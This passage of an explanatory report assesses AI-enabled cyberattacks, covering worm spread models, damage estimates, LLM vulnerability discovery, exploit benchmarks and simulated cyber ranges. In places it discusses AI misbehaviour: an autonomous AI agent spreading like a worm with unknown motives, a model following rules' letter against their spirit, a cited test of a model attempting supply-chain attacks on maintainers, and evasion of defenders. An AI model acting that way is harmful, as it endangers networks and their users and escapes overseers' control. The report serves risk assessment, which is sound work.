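*T* is the time when the worm has reached half of the vulnerable machines. The infected share grows exponentially well before *T*, with a doubling time of about 0.69/*K*, and levels off near 100% well after *T*. The model assumes that the worm picks addresses at random, that *K* is the same for every infected machine, and that nobody repairs anything during the outbreak.

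*K* depends on how many addresses each copy tries per second and how common the vulnerable software is. We can check this for Slammer. In the early phase, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, and at least 75,000 of the Internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. One copy should therefore have found about 0.07 victims a second, for a doubling time of about ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team's first report, gave a close figure of 8.5 seconds. Since 75,000 is a minimum, a higher count would shorten our estimate.

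A worm has to double about 16 times to grow from one machine to 75,000, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that takes two minutes and 16 seconds. The logistic curve is a little slower because of the (1 − *a*) factor, and it reaches 90% of the machines after about two and three-quarter minutes.

The real worm fell behind this schedule. Slides about the outbreak, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, show it following the exponential pattern for only about the first 40 seconds. After that, Slammer's own traffic slowed its spread. Copies on the same network competed for a shared connection, some routers crashed under the load, and some networks shut down altogether. At the early average rate, 75,000 machines would together have tried 300 million addresses a second. The actual peak, reached after about three minutes, was a little over 55 million. Moore and colleagues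 could not time individual infections precisely, so they say only that the worm passed 90% within ten minutes.

Within an hour, many network operators had begun to block Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and unlike that of most legitimate programs. This relieved the congestion but protected almost no machines, because nearly every vulnerable one was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automated defences could work against a worm that spread so fast.

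Patching is far too slow to stop a worm that spreads in ten minutes, though it can limit a later outbreak. Code Red switched itself off on the night of 19 July 2001 and revived on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues fitted a spread rate, *K*, of 1.8 per hour to the July outbreak and about 0.7 to the August one. Since the worm's code had not changed, the drop meant that there were fewer machines left to infect, and they inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between the outbreaks.

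Slammer spread quickly but was not the most harmful of the four. NotPetya did so much damage because it wiped data, so companies had to rebuild their systems before resuming work.

### How people arrive at damage totals

Within a year of the Morris worm, estimates of its cost differed widely, even though they covered the same few thousand machines over the same few days. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and computer security expert, estimated $2 million in lost computer time and labour, as Galperin (1988) reported in *Computer 'Virus' Infects Nation With Built-In Wile*. A trade newspaper estimated $98 million for downtime alone.

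Worldwide losses are harder still to estimate. In principle, researchers can calculate the loss from each type of crime by multiplying the number of potential victims, the share who fall victim and the average loss per incident, then add up the results. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Its own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total has three parts: $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence.

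One of their worked examples shows that the same data can produce estimates of global losses that differ ninefold, depending on a guess about what share of their losses victims report. In 2024 people reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's complaint centre, nearly all of them in the United States. The example assumes that the world loses 3.8 times as much as the United States because its economy is 3.8 times as large. The global total is then about $630 billion if victims report a tenth of their losses, and $70 billion if they report nine-tenths.

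Other errors can push the total in either direction. Victims usually report a loss when it happens, before some of them recover part of the money. Incident databases contain mostly large, well-publicised cases, so their averages are too high for a small business. Firms that sell security products publish many of the headline figures and have a reason to prefer large ones.

These problems also affect estimates for single attacks. In a March 2026 paper, Lukosiute and colleagues gave $10 billion as a high-end estimate of the damage from WannaCry. Four months later, Halstead and Righetti, who had co-written that paper, put the damage at about $1 billion.

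The $500 billion total also leaves out indirect costs, such as the sales a company loses while its systems are down, because they are hard to measure. For a worm that wipes data, these may well be the largest part of the damage. NotPetya's $10 billion and the yearly total probably cover different kinds of cost, so comparing them is not good evidence that worms are a minor problem.

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, two of the researchers who had studied Slammer, estimated the cost of the worst plausible worm attack on the United States. Their hypothetical worm used services common to Windows computers. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, described the method as a crude calculation meant to show how seriously society should take the threat. A post to a network operators' mailing list, *Worst cast [sic] worm damage estimates*, gave their range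 as $52 billion to $103 billion.

The same post listed estimates for ten real worms from a security firm called mi2g, including $37.1 billion for Sobig and $22.6 billion for MyDoom. Six of the ten exceed the $10 billion that Halstead and Righetti give for NotPetya, the most damaging attack of 2017. If mi2g was right, six worms that few people now remember each cost more than NotPetya, and the worst case was only a few times worse than an ordinary bad year. mi2g's figures were probably much too high. The post also raised the objection that some people rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year anyway, so a worm that forced them to do it once more might add little to their costs.

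Halstead and Righetti start from real attacks and reach a similar magnitude to Weaver and Paxson. They estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have done around $100 billion of damage with modest code changes, such as removing WannaCry's accidental kill switch and the limits that kept NotPetya focused on Ukraine. Starting from real attacks makes the estimate less speculative than one for an imaginary worm, but it still extrapolates tenfold to hundredfold from damage figures that are uncertain by a factor of several.

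Damage of $100 billion could also accumulate without any single disaster. If the $500 billion baseline is correct, a rise of about 20% in yearly cybercrime would be enough. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that existing attack methods could produce such a rise just by becoming more efficient. AI could therefore contribute to harm on the scale that some company safety policies are meant to prevent. They add that the data are too poor for anyone to detect such a rise directly.

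### What it would take to black out a country

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), by Matthew van der Merwe, estimates that an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is 700 million person-days without electricity, at a cost of around $140 each.

It is also about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. In the best-known case, in December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, or at most about 56,000 customer-days.

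Van der Merwe analyses two ways of closing the gap. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, keeping power off until the equipment is repaired or replaced. Or they could set off a cascade, in which each failure overloads other parts of the grid, and then keep operators from restoring service. He did not find one narrow technical problem on either route that an AI system could solve for the attackers. The main constraint is the capacity to apply many different skills to dozens or hundreds of targets. Knake reached a compatible view in an earlier memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*. He thought a successful attack "extremely difficult but not impossible", and expected it to need months of planning and significant resources.

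Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to a destructive worm, by contrast, is obtaining a single exploit that works on widely used software, gives the attacker a high level of access, and needs no action by the victim. The 2017 leak supports their argument, since two devastating worms followed within two months of such exploits becoming public. But it was only one leak, and states appear to have been behind both worms, so it does not show that amateurs could have done the rest of the work. If Halstead and Righetti are right, an AI system that is good at finding flaws and building exploits would bring a global worm much closer and a national blackout only somewhat closer.

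Grid attacks are limited by how well attackers can organise, and the most ambitious version of the AI scenario assumes that agents will do the organising. Van der Merwe's argument is therefore strong against the idea that better exploits alone will cause a catastrophic blackout, but weaker if agents can also study a hundred utilities at once, divide up the work and keep to one plan.

His other reasons concern who would carry out such an attack. AI that enabled low-skilled people to do $100 billion of damage by attacking a grid would probably create more serious dangers in other fields first. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, but outside a war the prospect of retaliation deters them, so it is unclear how much difference better tools would make. He therefore thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed at it alone. Attacks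 that do $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier, and he suggests they may be a more useful threshold.

The cost of a blackout is about as uncertain as the cost of a worm. In 2015 the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers disabling 50 of the nearly 700 generators in the north-eastern United States and causing a blackout of about four days. According to Fortune (2015), they put the loss at $243 billion, or $1 trillion if the hackers disabled twice as many generators. The $243 billion estimate is more than twice van der Merwe's $100 billion, even though the blackout lasts little more than half as long.

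Some scenarios include riots and looting as well as economic loss. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, doubts that the risk is as great as people fear, and uses hurricanes as evidence because they fairly often cut off power to large populations. The comparison is sensible but imperfect. People usually have days of warning before a hurricane, and repair crews can come from other regions, which they could not do if attackers had hit those regions too.

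### Attackers with no precedent

No worm has clearly done $100 billion of damage, but the record is too short to rule out a substantial yearly risk. The Internet of 1988 connected just over 60,000 computers, according to GAO, so the early years hardly count. If we start with Slammer in 2003 and assume that the yearly chance of such an event has stayed the same, even a 12% chance would produce 23 years without one about one time in twenty.

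The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful anyway, because the people who release worms have changed. Halstead and Righetti find that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this too difficult for individuals, and states have carried out the major attacks of recent years. If AI gave individuals that ability again, the quiet period since 2005 would be a poor guide to how often they would use it, and the period from 1998 to 2005 might be a better guide.

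Also, no attacker on record has combined great skill with a wish to do as much harm as possible everywhere. Morris did not intend to crash anything, Slammer carried no destructive instructions, and the makers of NotPetya targeted one country. An AI agent that attacked without instructions might have motives unlike any of these, or nothing we would call a motive, and we cannot estimate from past cases what it would choose to destroy.

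An AI agent that spread like a worm would still face physical limits. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit into a single packet. If an agent had to carry its own language model, and the model's files took up 500 gigabytes, each copy would take about 11 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Slammer could in theory have doubled 16 times in a little over two minutes, but the agent would need more than a week, which would give defenders time to notice. The agent could avoid this delay by keeping the model on a few servers and sending out small programs that take orders from it, but it would then have the same weak point as a campaign with one central commander.

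Other limits might not apply to an agent. The logistic model assumes a fixed number of vulnerable machines, but an agent that found new ways in would raise that number during the outbreak, and infections would start to climb again each time. None of the recorded worms could do this, so how much further an agent would spread depends on how well it can find and exploit new flaws by itself.

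## Tests of whether AI can find and exploit unknown flaws

Programs that search other programs for flaws are much older than language models. The standard method is fuzzing, in which one program feeds another slightly altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. To test the dental surgeries' appointment program, a fuzzer would start with an ordinary patient name and lengthen it, repeat parts of it or insert odd characters, perhaps thousands of times a second. It would also record which parts of the code each name caused to run, and further alter any name that caused a new part to run.

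A fuzzer changes a program's input at random, with no model of how the program works. If the program accepts only valid PDF files, or unpacks compressed data before reading it, nearly every change makes the input invalid, so the fuzzer rarely reaches the code behind that step. The other older approach is program analysis. Static analysis looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, and raises many false alarms because it often can't determine whether an attacker could reach the suspicious line. Symbolic execution solves equations to find an input that leads the program to a chosen line, but the equations become unmanageable in large programs.

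A language model can read code more like a human reviewer, and may notice that one function relies on a length that another function never checked. An agent using the model proposes a flaw, writes an input that should trigger it, runs the program on that input, and tries again if nothing happens. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied seven automated systems from this period and found that five combined language models with fuzzing. The models' failed attempts often gave the fuzzers better starting points.

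Running the program matters because a model can produce plausible claims far faster than people can disprove them. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and a model flags 90% of the flawed functions and 1% of the sound ones. It would report 9 real flaws and about 100 false ones. An automatic check that rejected 99% of the false claims would leave 9 real flaws and about one false one. The check usually relies on a sanitizer, a tool that halts the program as soon as it misuses memory or does something else it never should. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a contest in which the organisers used sanitizers to confirm that each flaw had been triggered.

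Some false reports pass this check. The crash may occur only under conditions no attacker could create, or someone may have already reported the flaw. The check can also reject real flaws. In the same contest, one flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded a correct finding.

Crashing a program falls far short of exploiting it. Lee and Brumley (2026) describe exploitation in *ExploitBench* as a ladder that starts with running one faulty line of code and ends with full control of the target. They criticize earlier tests of language models for counting a crash as success, which left out the hardest part.

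### The two DARPA contests

In August 2016, years before today's language models, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest between machines that find software flaws. For more than eight hours, seven systems found and patched flaws in software they had never seen and looked for weaknesses in their opponents' copies. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million and an invitation to play against human experts at the DEF CON hacking conference. The contest's manager, Mike Walker, told DARPA (2016) that any finish there except last place would be shocking.

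The software in DARPA's first contest, in 2016, was custom-built for the event. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the second contest, says the first used simplified programs on a contrived computer architecture, while the second used real open-source software, whose code anyone can read. In the second contest's final, in August 2025, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

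DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. The systems in the final also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and Zhang and colleagues later raised that number to 25.

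DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. In its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is any successful submission, such as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, or a verdict on someone else's bug report, so $152 is not the cost per flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's count. The $5,000 includes the cost of the patches and of several teams finding the same flaw.

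The 86% also overstates what language models contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without any language model, on the planted flaws under good laboratory conditions, and it found 34 of the 63. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of these were in challenges that showed the systems a recent change to the code, which told them roughly where to look. Other flaws required an input in a complicated file format, or one that survived several rounds of decoding. The models could work out what input the program expected by reading its code.

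These results also bear on whether attackers and defenders would find the same flaws. Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 of the 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which comes to at least 51 finds, or more than two systems per flaw on average. That is far more overlap than Ablon and Bogart found in their older records. The contest is weak evidence about ordinary software, because the organisers chose the flaws and every team searched the same few programs at the same time. Still, the overlap is what we would expect if similar tools tend to find similar flaws, which would help defenders who search early.

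Many of the failures had nothing to do with hacking. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, took up about a terabyte of disk space when compiled for testing, which probably disabled two of the leading systems. Another system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of memory and crashed. An attacker who left agents running unsupervised would face similar breakdowns but, unlike the contestants, could restart the agents.

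Fixes also proved harder to check than discoveries, because a single run can prove that a flaw exists, but tests cannot prove that a patch has removed it and changed nothing else. Zhang and colleagues had two agents patch the planted flaws, then asked experts to review every patch that had passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches from one agent and 26 of the 57 from the other. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program draw edges in the wrong colours. The contest systems with more thorough checks did better, but even the two highest scorers submitted wrong patches 16% to 21% of the time.

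### From a few models to most of them

In 2025, language models still found flaws much more easily than they exploited them. In *CVE-Bench*, a test on critical flaws in real web applications, the best agents exploited at most 13% of them. Forescout, a security company, found that 55% of the models it tested failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop exploits. Infosecurity Magazine reported that when Forescout tested 50 models in 2026, all completed the research tasks and half built working exploits by themselves.

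The 50 models included commercial models, open ones and some sold on underground markets, so the ability had spread well beyond the few companies with the strongest models. DeepSeek 3.2, one of the cheaper models, could handle basic tasks, and running the whole set cost less than $0.70. Forescout also found four zero-days in OpenNDS, which manages logins on public wireless networks. Its researchers had missed one of them when they examined the code by hand. A Forescout executive concluded that widely available models now exceed human capability. One missed flaw is too little evidence for that claim, but it does show that a model can usefully check experts' work.

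### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners could use the model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

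Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic withheld most of the details to avoid helping attackers before the flaws were fixed, so outsiders cannot check the total. Mozilla's result is easier to trust because Mozilla acted on it, fixing the 271 flaws it found in version 150 of the Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

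The Firefox result is evidence that even a well-studied browser can have many flaws left. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, Firefox was not as far along the curve as years of professional scrutiny might imply. If later searches with equally good models find far fewer flaws, that would suggest the supply is running out, but one release can't show this.

Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself and publishes running totals for this work. The table gives the figures for 2 November 2026 from its coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026), which covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

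| Stage | Findings | Whose judgement the number reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Judged to be real | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Outside firms for 1,862; no outside check for 3,225 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 | Maintainers, but an answer need not confirm the flaw |
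| Fixed | 629 | Maintainers |

The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. We can't assume the same rate for all 37,966 candidates, because the firms have reviewed only about a sixth of them and Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most serious. "Real" also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code.

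The model's severity ratings were less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws but only 1,094 to be high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten real flaws.

The 629 fixes are the most reliable number in the table, but probably an undercount, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them. The public records include flaws in the Linux kernel, the office program LibreOffice and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's Internet traffic. Mythos Preview also built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, another encryption library. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, but the maintainers have fixed the flaw.

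The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of the May figures. He objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. The objection about patches still has force, since 4,458 of the 5,087 reported flaws had no known fix in November. The objection about details is weaker now that Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding before disclosure and many of the details afterwards, so outsiders can check the two against each other.

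*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, compared Mythos Preview with other models on old versions of open-source applications with known flaws. The model had up to 80 actions to find a flaw and prove that it could exploit it. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller, and a cheaper model given more time could be more accurate for less money. So Schneier was probably wrong if he meant that the model had no advantage, but right to doubt that only Mythos could do this work.

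Ziegler also found that Mythos Preview was better at reading code than at proving that a flaw was exploitable. Removing access to the running website hurt its results more than removing the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. XBOW has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells this kind of access, but the finding is consistent with the earlier point about checking claims against a running program. The model's judgement was also uneven. It correctly judged which scripts were safe to run against a live website 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Ziegler says that it often followed the letter of the rules at the expense of their spirit.

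*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a forum post by a security tester, examines a report by the company AISLE that cheaper models could identify the same flaws as Mythos. A critic replied that the smaller models had rediscovered only a simple flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and had missed a more complex one in OpenBSD. Rediscovery is also an easier test if the tester already knows which code to show the model, because an attacker or defender with millions of lines to search would first have to find that code.

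### What the reports are like to receive

Open-source software depends heavily on volunteers, and some of them were tired of AI reports long before they heard of Glasswing. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers have received large numbers of low-quality reports written with AI. Its own reports were better, but some maintainers still asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average.

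Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. His project joined an effort that produced 45 AI findings, and 41 of them identified real problems, about the same accuracy as the outside firms reported for Mythos Preview in May. Stenberg was grateful for the help but found most of the problems trivial. They tended to be faults that no user had ever run into, and eleven were still waiting for attention when he wrote about the effort. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed that trivial.

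Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may benefit more from such reports, as Mozilla evidently did. But Stenberg's experience shows that accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness, because an accurate report about a harmless fault still takes up time that a maintainer could have spent on a dangerous one.

Companies that can fix their own code patch flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic's reports to open-source projects had led to less than a third as many known fixes by November, although the severity of the flaws may differ. Anthropic attributes the difference to customers not having to send a report to a volunteer and wait.

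### GPT-6 Astra and the perfect score

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench when OpenAI ran the model without production safeguards. But on Irregular's FrontierCyber test, it solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

FrontierCyber tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets an objective that testers can verify, such as running a command on the target, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a way to reach the objective in advance. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. It also ran CyScenarioBench, which tests longer, multi-stage operations.

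| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. The zero on Elite should also be read with some caution, because Gooding reports only seven Elite challenges in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article on the website of the security firm Socket. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each Elite challenge would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time.

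On FrontierCyber, Astra found an unknown flaw in the latest release of a widely used database program and built an exploit that let it run commands on the server. It also took control of the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages. But for that challenge, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a second exploit to get past the sandbox.

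ExploitBench tests a narrower skill. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it consists of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. All are n-days, or already known flaws, so the model doesn't have to discover anything. Exploiting them is still hard because the software's normal defences are on. Gooding explains that the model receives the known flaw, the patch, both versions of the program and debugging tools.

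The scoring is also generous, because it combines what the model achieves in five attempts at each flaw. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. Some of the answers may also have been in Astra's training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one in the same software, and used that instead. To reduce this problem, OpenAI built an internal test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra still did much better than Sol and also found two unknown flaws.

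The two scores don't conflict, because ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in one piece of software into an exploit, while FrontierCyber mostly measures whether it can find its own way into many different products. FrontierCyber is therefore closer to autonomous zero-day attacks. ExploitBench is close to what an attacker does after learning about a flaw from its published fix. Astra's perfect score suggests that, at least for this kind of software, the difficulty of turning a patch into an exploit no longer gives much protection to users who are slow to update.

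In May, the best models were still some way from a perfect score. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5, though Mythos Preview had occasional hints from people. Astra reached 100% less than four months later.

OpenAI's strongest evidence on unknown flaws comes from trials supervised by specialists. In one, they gave Astra a browser's source code, the usual research tools, Internet access and up to 64 helper agents, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra found several zero-days and got past the sandbox in 29 hours. The investigators then noticed that the test version lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that release. In a second trial, Astra started with an account on a machine running a hardened operating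 system and gained higher privileges within 12 hours.

This goes further than anything Irregular observed. One reason may be that 64 agents working for more than a day can try many more ideas than a single agent with a small budget. If so, Astra's failures in Irregular's tests reflect limits on time and money, and a rich attacker might get further. Another possible reason is that OpenAI chose two targets, while Irregular tested hundreds of objectives.

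### What the tests leave out

The testers give the model its target. In most of these tests it can run the software any number of times, and in many it can read the source code. Attackers can do the same with Firefox or the Linux kernel, since anyone can download them, but they can't download a bank's internal payment system. Ziegler points out that even with public software, many exploitable weaknesses come from how an organisation has configured and combined its programs. A model has to find those weaknesses on the live system.

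The tests also have no defenders watching for attacks. An agent that crashes a test database 50 times before its exploit works still passes, but in a monitored company the first crash might have set off an alarm. Irregular included some tasks on evasion, or avoiding security tools. Astra scored 52% on them and its predecessor, Sol, scored 51%, even though Astra more than doubled Sol's score on FrontierCyber. Evasion matters most for coordinated attacks that need many hidden footholds. Testing whether AI can carry out a whole intrusion requires a different kind of test, on simulated networks.

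The scores also don't measure what happens to a flaw after a model finds it. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainer releases a patch, but notes that users may not have installed it. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that defenders know about, but we don't know how much it has reduced the number that attackers can use.

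## Tests of complete attacks on simulated networks

A working exploit is often only the start of an intrusion. Suppose a chain of dental surgeries keeps its patient records at head office. An agent that got in through one branch's appointment program would have to work out how the branch connects to head office, find a password for the head office system, and log in. If the password had expired, the agent would have to notice this and look for another way in, preferably before repeated failed logins locked the account.

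Testers study complete attacks on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where an attack can be carried out in full without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has built several. AISI describes its early ranges as networks of computers, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a chain of attacks. The attacker starts with access to the network.

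Simpler tests use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's work, criticises these challenges for being too simple and for representing defenders' monitoring poorly.

Success on single tasks is also weak evidence that a model can combine them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often write code or analyse a network well, then fail when they have to put such tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or fix their own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra still shows some of this gap. It solved 20 of the 22 single-skill challenges in Irregular's tests at least once, but its average success on the longer scenarios was 59%. Part of the difference comes from how success was counted, because solving a challenge at least once is easier than solving it every time.

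Some of it may come from length alone, as in the earlier example of seven tools used in sequence. An agent that completed each step of a 32-step attack 95% of the time would finish only 19% of its attacks if it gave up at the first failure, but 92% if it could retry each failed step once with the same chance of success. The ability to recover from mistakes may therefore matter more than skill at any one step. For the same reason, a fairly small improvement in a model can turn a very low score on a range into a very high one.

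### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

An attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small company network, takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI let the strongest models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulated attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. Mythos Preview did much better on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, solving 73% of them.

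Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit on computing, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score on the range. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the best models seem to improve. A score of 3 in 10 therefore depends partly on how much computing AISI allowed.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With samples this small, the newer version of Mythos Preview would do this much better than the older one about one time in six by chance, even if the two were equally good. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. That makes luck a less likely explanation.

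Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself. The newer version got through both parts. Causing a national blackout would be much harder. By van der Merwe's analysis, it would require many different skills at dozens or hundreds of targets, whereas Cooling Tower tests one target at a time.

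On both ranges, the model starts with access to the network. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges published in June, the AI system must first find a way in from outside, then establish a foothold, explore the internal network and spread to several computers. The paper concluded that the systems available then could find flaws, exploit them and extend an intrusion, but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". GPT-6 Astra came out about three months later.

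### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the range's defences: the corporate, management and research systems are in separate parts of the network, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the computers sign or encrypt the messages they send one another.

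Unlike the designers of The Last Ones, who planted a series of weaknesses that led to the goal, Zero Energy's designers planted none, so nobody knew beforehand that a solution existed. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected that no public model would solve the range in 2026.

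Each attempt began on a computer with network access and common security-testing tools, but without a login to the company's systems. AISI told the models to obtain the hash of an administrator's password, a scrambled form of the password that would give them control of the research division's Windows machines, and left them to find a method. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for three OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November.

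| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem.

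Several news reports gave a much shorter time than the table. The Jakarta Post wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours". Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this was its fastest run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median of 15.4 hours is a better guide to what an attacker could expect, since about half the runs took longer.

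The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed Mythos Preview for each attempt on The Last Ones. Different models may divide text into tokens differently, but a larger budget is unlikely to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on a harder network. At $168 each, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800, which is low enough to matter for attacks on many targets. Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Twelve runs of these lengths would fit into those four days only if some ran at the same time.

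The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their scores did. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy provides the closest public evidence on whether models can devise and execute whole attacks on hardened targets, the condition for OpenAI's Critical level that Astra's designation did not settle. The models had only a goal, and they devised new techniques to reach it on a network that AISI considers hardened. It is less clear whether the attack was end-to-end, because of where the models started.

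### What made the test easier or harder than a real attack

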